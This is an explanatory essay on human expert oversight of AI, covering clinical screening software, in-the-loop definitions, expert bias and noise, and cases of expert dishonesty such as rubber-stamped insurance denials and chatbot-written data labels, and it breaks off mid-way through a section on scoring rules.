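# Human expert oversight in AI design: the case against relying on it, the case for it, and how clinical AI combines experts and algorithms

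## What experts do in an AI system

Expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a qualified person shapes an AI system, tests it, reviews its output or can stop it. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use such oversight, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People disagree about how far designers should depend on experts. Experts make mistakes, disagree with each other and in some cases lie, but they also know things that nobody has managed to turn into a formula. Medicine is a good place to examine the dispute because clinical researchers can often score doctors and software against the same standard.

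### Four roles in one screening system

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes and a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for the disease in an ordinary primary-care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software asks for new ones if the images aren't good enough. Within seconds, it returns either a referral to an eye-care professional or a recommendation to repeat the screening in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). No doctor looks at the photographs first. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff,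 Lavin and colleagues, 2018), a study that the software's maker funded, defines autonomy as a use that removes the requirement for review by human experts.

Experts shaped IDx-DR from the start, because somebody had to decide what it should detect. Eye specialists grade retinopathy on a severity scale named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). IDx-DR is meant to flag anyone at level 35 or above in either eye, and anyone with macular edema, a swelling in the central part of the retina. That cutoff follows professional guidance, under which people with no disease or mild disease return in a year and people with anything worse go for evaluation.

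Experts also supplied assumptions about what the disease looks like. The software has separate detectors for the lesions that clinicians already recognised as signs of the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), hemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single answer. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that these signs are the same in every ethnic group, so a system built on them has less risk of ethnic bias. A designer could instead have let a neural network find its own patterns in labelled photographs, but someone would still have had to set the disease threshold.

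The choice of question also determines what the software may miss. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and in the trial it cleared 6 of the 11 people whose photographs showed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of that disease. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma, but they do not count these cases as errors because the software was not meant to detect them.

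Labelling is a separate job. The detectors learned from more than a million small patches of retinal images, taken from people with and without the disease. This kind of learning requires someone or something to mark which patches contain a lesion. For the test, three experienced readers at a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded wider and sharper photographs of the same patients without seeing the software's results. Their majority vote counted as the correct answer, which the researchers needed to calculate the accuracy figure they showed the FDA.

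Most people take "oversight" to mean reviewing outputs, but experts do little of that in IDx-DR. An eye-care provider examines the patients the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but should not lead to needless treatment. Nobody with specialist training checks the patients it clears. In other clinical systems, experts review outputs much more closely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks suspect regions on head scans and estimates the probability of a bleed. Radiologists or emergency clinicians examine the marks and make the decision, a senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the system's performance.

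Finally, someone has to answer for the result. With a conventional scan, that is largely the doctor who reads it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. Clinicians are still involved, since the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* classes the software as a prescription device. Whoever answers for a system also needs the power to act on its faults. In the head-scan example, a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected patients and report the fault to the vendor.

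### Why arguments about oversight go astray

People use "oversight" for all four of these roles, and Gaube and colleagues find no common understanding of the term. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines it as monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and adds that it can happen during design, in real time or in audits after the decision. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, similarly distinguish design time, run time and inspection time. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the human "loop" across requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance, which seems to include almost everyone on a project.

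"Human in the loop" also has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data among them, and trace them to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Two of these meanings appear in retinal screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* uses the phrase in its subtitle for active learning, a method in which a system repeatedly selects the training examples it is least certain about for a person to label. The same article describes IDx-DR, under its newer name LumineticsCore, as a design that moves the clinician out of the loop. Both uses are defensible, but a reader who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that clinicians contributed nothing to IDx-DR.

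Much of the dispute over experts comes from applying an argument about one expert role to another. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which board-certified ophthalmologists, examining eyes directly with a lens, caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. These figures are evidence against having a lone ophthalmologist with a lens check the software's work, but not against having three trained readers vote on high-quality photographs. The figures themselves depend on such readers, because the ophthalmologists were scored against the ETDRS standard, which takes expertise to apply.

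In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) write that AI can "eliminate the reliance on expert readers", and then score their software, AEYE-DS, against the majority vote of three certified readers. This is consistent, because the researchers want to end only the routine reliance in which a specialist reads every patient's photographs days or weeks after the visit. Quoted alone, though, the phrase could easily be misread as a claim about experts in general.

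Needing experts for one task also does not show that they are needed for another. A developer may need experts to label test images but not to approve each output once the system is in use. A hospital needs someone to answer for a diagnosis, but that person may not have to look at every scan.

### In the loop and on the loop

Experts who work alongside a running system are usually described as either "in the loop" or "on the loop". An expert in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. An expert on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions; otherwise the system proceeds without them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

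*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and as on the loop if the process yields decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. It compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. It illustrates the difference with two neighbouring steps on a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so nothing happens if the operator has fallen asleep. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion, so the action goes ahead if the operator is asleep.

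The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. A person can control the braking only by adjusting the trigger distances beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. In retinal screening, for example, the specialist who sees a referred patient must approve treatment but has no part in the screening result.

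Baum and Laux go further and reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene. By this definition, someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without looking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, treat the human in the loop as a common form of oversight. This is closer to ordinary usage, since most hospitals would name the radiologist who signs a report as the overseer. The narrower definition is still useful as a warning that a required signature proves a person was present, but not that they checked anything.

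### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

To compare experts, software, and the two combined, researchers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as true when scoring. In retinal screening, this is usually the readers' majority vote. Even a very good reference standard can be wrong about whether a patient has the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the center of the retina in 19 patients, but the reading center had identified only 6 of them from photographs. If the researchers had used photographs alone, they would have counted the other 13 as free of that swelling.

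Once there is a reference standard, three quantities describe most of a screening test's performance. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Prevalence, a property of the patients rather than the test, is the share of the tested group that has the disease. In the first of their three studies, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, report a sensitivity of 92.98%, a specificity of 91.36% and a prevalence of 12.3%. For 1,000 such patients, these rates give roughly the following results.

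| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 114 | 76 | 190 |
| Software clears the patient | 9 | 801 | 810 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the "disease present" column (114 of 123) and specificity from the "disease absent" column (801 of 877). But a doctor seeing a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill, which comes from the top row (114 of 190, or 60%). Two in every five alarms are false, even though sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%.

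That result depends on prevalence. If the same software screens 1,000 people of whom only 10 have the disease, it will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 86 healthy people, so about nine in ten alarms will be false. Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a screening test, because software that cleared everyone in that group would be right 99% of the time without finding any disease.

By the table's figures, an expert who checked only the flagged patients would read 190 sets of photographs and could remove false alarms, but would not see the 9 missed cases. To find those, the expert would have to read the other 810 sets, where the system is wrong about once in ninety. Arithmetic cannot settle how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the measure of patient safety, and they discussed the targets for sensitivity and specificity with the FDA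 before the trial, so experts had made a choice here too.

### Three positions

Some designers would use expert judgement only where nobody has yet found a substitute for it. The substitute may be a statistical formula, trained software or, in the most ambitious proposals, a mathematical proof that a system meets a formal statement of what it must or must not do (its specification).

Others would rely on experts because they believe only experts can judge whether a model's assumptions fit the world, decide what counts as a correct answer, notice failures that no designer listed in advance, and answer to the people a decision harms. Gaube and colleagues describe a growing tendency to regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

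A third group would divide the work between experts and software. For example, experts might set the disease threshold and the reference standard, while software issues the routine results and a clinician sees the patients whose photographs it cannot grade. The EDPS lists the belief that human-machine combinations simply work better as a flawed assumption, so supporters of this approach have to specify who does which task and show that the arrangement works better than the alternatives.

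## The case that expert judgement is prone to error

Since the 1920s, researchers have given the facts of a case to both a professional and a formula and checked which predicted the outcome better. The formula usually does at least as well. Other researchers have asked many professionals to judge the same case, and the answers often differ more than people in the profession expect. These findings are the main scientific argument against relying on expert judgement. Most of the experiments tested experts' own predictions, though, so applying the results to experts who supervise a machine requires a further inference.

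### Formulas against professionals

Psychologists call a prediction "clinical" when a person weighs the facts in their head, whether or not that person works in a clinic. Mechanical prediction combines the facts by a fixed rule, such as an equation, a table or a computer program, so the same facts always give the same answer.

The rule can be as crude as a count. In a 1928 study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996) know of no earlier comparison between experts and a formula (*Comparative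 Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Burgess did, however, rely on expert opinion to decide which facts were favourable.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He scored one as a win for the clinicians, but a critic soon showed that it should have counted as a draw. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the professionals, who often had more information. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades from an aptitude score, a school record, several further tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

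A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a much larger gap. Psychiatric staff predicted at a case conference how well each patient would do, and a researcher made separate predictions from a 30-item scale. Grove and Meehl reprint the results for five outcome groups, which work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists across all 343 patients. The staff also judged how the patients had fared, which probably helped their own score. But many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale depended on their judgement even though it combined those impressions better than they did.

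Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the same point with a medical example in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The researchers built the formula on 100 patients and tested it on the other 93. Dawes, Faust and Meehl insist on testing a formula on new cases because it looks more accurate on the cases used to build it.

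Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, then gathered 136 studies on health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to success in job training. They included only studies in which clinicians and a formula made predictions about the same people, and left out those in which the formula had facts the clinician lacked. They also dropped comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to judge hard cases. To compare the studies, they converted every result to a common scale and took the median difference between the two methods within each study.

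In their summary of that work, Grove and Meehl count one method as better only if it leads by a practically important margin, roughly 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies (47%), clinicians did better in 8 (6%), and the other 64 were close to a draw. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues report that formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

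People can disagree about how to count the draws. Grove and Meehl would credit them to the formula, since applying a formula usually costs less than convening a case conference. But a hospital that already employs the clinicians might reasonably see little reason to replace them with a formula that only matches them. The evidence is also old, and much of it comes from clinical psychology. It shows that professionals often combine facts poorly, but we can't infer from it how a radiologist today would compare with a current image classifier.

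### Bias and noise

Experts err partly because they are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a simple equation that imitated how that clinician weighed the 11 test scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, write that the only plausible explanation is that each equation kept the clinician's policy but dropped the day-to-day variation in applying it. Robyn Dawes later found that even cruder linear models can do well.

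This unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is noise, while bias is error in one direction. Their contributions to total error add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose four radiologists measure a tumour that is really 20 mm across and get 15, 21, 23 and 29 mm. Their average is 22 mm, so the bias is 2 mm. The readings differ from that average by −7, −1, +1 and +7 mm. The squares of these differences average 25, so the noise (the standard deviation of the readings) is 5 mm. The errors against the true size are −5, +1, +3 and +9 mm, and their squares average 29, which is 2² + 5², the squared bias plus the squared noise. This formula holds because every error is the shared bias plus that reader's deviation from the average. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we square the errors and average them.

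The average of these radiologists' four readings is only 2 mm out, but noise accounts for most of the error in their individual readings. Using that average would cut the squared error from 29 to 4. The majority vote of three readers in the IDx-DR trial relies on a similar principle. However, pooling can't remove a bias that all the readers share. Extra readers in that trial would probably still have missed much of the central swelling that the scans revealed, because they would have seen the same photographs.

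The formula also treats a measurement that is 5 mm too large and one that is 5 mm too small as equally bad. This suits measurement better than cancer diagnosis, where a missed case and a false alarm have very different consequences.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote about noise in their 2021 book *Noise*. Their best-known example comes from a large insurance company, where Kahneman gave the same realistic cases to a group of underwriters, who set premiums. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* describes a 2015 exercise with 48 underwriters. In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says there were 50 and that the cases concerned fraud cover for financial firms.

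The researchers took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. The median result was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, which is the difference between premiums of $7,250 and $12,750. For claims adjusters, who decide payouts, the median was 43%. In a survey for the book, 828 executives in various industries said how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and their median answer was 10%.

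The exercise measured noise without anyone knowing the correct premium, so a company can run a similar one even when outcomes take years to become known. But without the correct premium, it could not show which underwriters were wrong or whether the group as a whole charged too much. Accounts of the exercise don't name the company, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

### Disagreement among pathologists and radiologists

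Expert error is better documented in medicine. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The three specialists had first judged the cases independently, and all three agreed on only 75% of them before discussion.

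These figures overstate disagreement in daily practice, because the researchers chose many difficult cases and allowed only one slide per patient and no second opinions. In a 2016 follow-up, Elmore and colleagues estimated that about 92% of readings would match the consensus for the usual mix of US biopsies. But the earlier figures are more relevant to a woman whose biopsy is near the border of atypia.

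Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. In a 2017 study, *Pathologists' Diagnosis of Invasive Melanoma and Melanocytic Proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues gave pathologists the same skin biopsy slides twice, at least eight months apart. When pathologists first placed a slide in the most serious of five classes, they chose that class again 83% of the time, compared with 35% for the second-mildest class. Because the same person made both readings, differences in experience or training can't explain the disagreement.

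Radiologists vary too. *Noise* cites a study of mammograms in which some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed half, while false alarm rates ranged from 1% to 64%. These ranges describe the most extreme radiologists, so they show little about how much two typical ones differ. Some of the spread may also reflect different thresholds, since a radiologist who calls more scans abnormal will tend to miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. The variation still affects patients, who rarely know which kind of radiologist they have.

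Percentage agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers look at the same 100 scans, each calls 10 abnormal, and they agree on 90. Their answers must then break down as follows.

| | Reader B: abnormal | Reader B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: abnormal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A: normal | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds excellent. But if both readers had picked their 10 abnormal scans at random, they would both have said "abnormal" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "normal" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). They would have agreed on about 82 scans without looking at any. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

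kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The score is low because the two readers agreed on only 5 of the 15 scans that at least one of them called abnormal, which the 90% figure doesn't show.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each answer is. If each reader had called 50 of the 100 scans abnormal and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. Comparing kappas from a screening program and a specialist clinic is therefore risky. Kappa also cannot detect shared bias, since two readers who make the same mistakes will score 1. When experts disagree this much, measuring software against their labels can also distort its test scores.

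### The broken-leg exception

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Sticking with 84% would be absurd. Broken legs are too rare for a sensible designer to include in the equation, but many different rare facts can together affect a fair number of patients.

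Defenders of expert judgement often cite this example, and it does show that a formula can miss something decisive. But Grove and Meehl argue that, for yes-or-no predictions, clinicians beat a formula only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with it. When they agree with it, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. If a clinician overrules the formula in 15 cases out of 100 and is right in 5, the clinician fixes 5 errors and creates 10. Clinicians rarely beat the formula in the studies, so most of their departures from it were probably mistakes. They may find this hard to believe because they remember the patients for whom their instinct was right.

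The broken leg is also an unusually clear example, because anyone can see the cast and predict how the injury will affect a person's plans. A parole board that thinks an offender has "turned a corner" may be wrong both about the fact and about what follows from it.

But Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Many disagreements with the formula may arise because the clinician weighed the usual facts badly or inconsistently, rather than because of special circumstances. A few excellent corrections could be mixed in with these errors, and telling clinicians never to overrule the formula would lose them. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians might do best to overrule the formula only when the evidence is very strong, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

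### When expert intuition can be trusted

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, they expected to disagree but largely agreed. They regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. It can develop only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe broad agreement since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

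Nurses in neonatal intensive care appear to meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first the nurses could not explain how. The researchers interviewed the nurses in detail about particular babies and identified a set of warning signs, which they then used to train new nurses. A few of the signs were the opposite of those in adults. Some were new to the medical literature, so a formula built only from that literature would have missed them.

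Doctors have a mixed record. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment but stress that a professional can be expert at one task and poor at another. Adjusting an anaesthetic probably meets their conditions, since the patient's blood pressure and breathing respond within minutes. Much bedside care of patients who visibly improve or get worse within hours probably does too.

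Reading screening mammograms only partly meets the conditions. The scans contain real signs of cancer, but a radiologist may not learn for years, if ever, that a woman they cleared had the disease. Pathologists also lack feedback, because their diagnosis often becomes the official answer and nothing later corrects it. Training sets with known outcomes can supply some of the missing feedback. Predicting suicide or the length of a psychiatric stay meets the conditions less well, because the cues are weak and the outcome comes late. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in these two tasks, although they also did in diagnosing throat infections.

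Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself. His predictions came true, which gave him every reason to feel confident. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and they advise looking instead at the task and at the expert's chances to learn it.

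Kahneman and Klein also think algorithms do much better than people in two situations. The first is when cues are weak, because an algorithm finds them more easily and applies them consistently. The second is when the task is highly predictable, because people then fail mainly through lapses of attention, which may be true of screening thousands of mostly normal scans. But building an algorithm requires a suitable list of variables, an outcome that someone can measure reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. Retinal screening for diabetes meets these requirements well, but a rare disease with a few dozen known patients provides too few cases.

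### Does the evidence apply to overseeing a machine?

This argument applies most directly when a reviewer looks at the same case as the software and decides whether to change the software's answer. That decision is a clinical judgement, open to the same bias and noise. If different reviewers would decide differently about the same output, a patient's result may depend on who is on duty, even if the program is perfectly consistent.

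However, a reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still be useful. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, the reviewer alone would be right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. The reviewer would disagree with 8 of the software's 10 errors, but also with 18 of its 90 correct answers. If the reviewer's view always prevailed, accuracy would fall to 80%. If the reviewer overruled the software only on strong evidence, say in six cases, and was right in five, accuracy would rise to 94%. The meta-analysis doesn't show which result is closer to real life, because it compared two ways of making a prediction, not a formula alone with a formula that a person could overrule. Reviewers also have to notice the errors, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

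The evidence applies less to experts who decide which facts to collect or who describe what they see on a slide. In the electroshock and Hodgkin's studies, the formulas that outperformed experts relied on that kind of expert work. The experiments also did not test whether people can tell when a formula has stopped working because the patients or the equipment have changed. Kahneman and Klein, who differ about intuition, agree that algorithms must remain under human supervision because such changes can occur.

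Some of that supervision needs little intuition. Grove and Meehl point out that a trainee or a clerk could check a borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. But someone has to find out what happened to the patients. To count the misses in retinal screening, a clinic would have to arrange proper examinations for a sample of the people the software cleared.

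## The case that experts can be dishonest or serve other interests

Some experts don't report what they believe, though research on bias and noise mostly assumes they do. A researcher may invent patients, and a paid witness may lean towards the client. A company doctor may sign decisions without reading them, and someone hired to label data may hand in a chatbot's answers. Not all of these people set out to deceive. Invented patients and chatbot-generated labels corrupt the data that developers use to build and test an AI system, while a doctor who signs without reading removes a check on its output.

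### Invented patients

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), the British anaesthetist John Carlisle looked for false data in 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the other 373 he had only the summary figures in the manuscript. He reported false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) but in only 6 of the 373 (2%). He classed 40 of the 153 as "zombies", trials with flaws so serious that nobody should rely on them.

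The journal did not choose the 153 trials at random, so 44% is not an estimate for medical research as a whole. Carlisle also relied on his own judgement, and a block of repeated numbers in a spreadsheet can come from careless copying as well as fraud. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that someone who sees only the summary figures will miss most false data. AI developers who build on published trials usually see only those figures.

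False results can also reach a system indirectly. According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*, the World Health Organization's guidelines on giving extra oxygen around surgery drew on papers by one research group that were later retracted. The WHO has since revised the guidelines. Software built to follow the earlier version would have repeated the error even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

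### Loyalty to the side that pays

Courts in the United States often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about how dangerous an offender is. Experts hired by the prosecution tend to judge offenders to be more dangerous than experts hired by the defence do, but that alone doesn't prove bias, because lawyers can pick experts whose views already suit them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) removed that explanation by choosing each expert's side themselves. They offered experienced experts a free workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, and 108 of them reviewed the same case files. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. Each expert scored four offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

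The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports an experiment in which experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was much larger on the instrument that relied more on the expert's judgement. This supports the case for fixed rules, which leave less room for loyalty to affect the score. But the experiment doesn't show that the experts lied. If they believed their scores, telling them to be honest would not help much.

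### Signatures without review

Many US states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, and interviews with its former staff. Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The company had listed which tests and treatments it would pay for with which diagnoses, and a computer flagged claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

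The records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna had a financial reason to work this way. In 2014, its staff estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would let the company reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. In another document, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who did, a doctor, had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test. Cigna rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

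Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that it reviews claims after patients have received their care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. The judge had already found that PxDx played no part in the denials of three of the six people suing, but he let part of the case proceed. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes him rejecting Cigna's argument that its plans allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His ruling decided only whether the suit could go ahead. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto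 Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

Some of this may be due to pressure from employers rather than the doctors' characters. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said her managers threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She had been catching mistakes, including a file in which a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said the error would have led to a denial. Her account suggests that an employer that demands speed can make a careful reviewer sign off without checking properly. Any hospital that asks doctors to approve AI output could do the same.

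### Labels that came from a machine

Developers pay people to label data because they want human judgements. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked online workers to summarise medical texts and estimated that language models produced between 33% and 46% of the summaries. However, language models are good at summarising, and the estimate depended on fallible software for detecting machine-written text.

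*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers recruited 408 workers on Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, who donated their ChatGPT histories and work records. They checked whether ChatGPT had helped with each of 712,930 submissions. It had helped with only 1%, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. The heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

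Workers received payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the researchers could confirm both a ban on AI and a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions included ratings, choices or other short answers. Prolific's detector for machine-written text does not screen such answers, though labels often take that form.

The 1% figure may overstate dishonesty because it includes help that a study allowed, or understate it because it leaves out other chatbots, which most of the donors also used. The workers were also ordinary research participants, so the figure may not hold for radiologists who label scans under contract. Even if each submission independently had only a 1% chance of AI help, a study with 100 submissions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one assisted answer. This may partly explain why 44% of the 155 researchers surveyed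 in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) had noticed language-model use in their data.

Such labels are especially damaging in a test set. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 350 people label quotations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, language models scored better. These annotators did nothing wrong, because the researchers had supplied the suggestions. Someone who secretly copies a chatbot's answers would distort the test in the same way, and the developer would not know to correct for it.

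### Why more experts don't solve the problem

Averaging reduces noise but not a bias that all the experts share, and a common incentive gives them one. For the average of *n* experts with the same bias and independent noise, the error formula becomes:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

Suppose radiologists measure tumours for a drug trial, each with independent random error that has a standard deviation of 5 mm. The company running the trial wants the tumours to shrink, so every radiologist subtracts 4 mm from each measurement. The expected squared error is 41 for one radiologist (16 + 25), about 22 for the average of four, and just over 16 for the average of a hundred. Hiring more radiologists from the same company can't bring it below 16, because averaging reduces the random error but not the 4 mm they all subtract.

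Checking whether experts disagree won't expose the problem either. If everyone subtracts the same 4 mm, their readings are as close together as before. Doctors who approve everything and annotators who all copy the same chatbot would both score 100% on percentage agreement. The annotators would also get a perfect kappa, because their labels vary from item to item.

People who cheat can also adapt to the checks. Someone who invents patients can learn which patterns reveal false data, whereas random errors don't become harder to find because someone is looking for them.

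In court, prosecution and defence experts have opposing incentives, so averaging their opinions may cancel some of the bias if the two are biased by about the same amount. Averaging offers no such protection when one company selects and pays the whole panel, because the experts' incentives then all favour the same side.

### Paying experts to be honest

A proper scoring rule is a way of paying forecasters so that they do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

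Consider an expert who believes that a patient has a 0.7 chance of relapse. This is how three possible reports compare.

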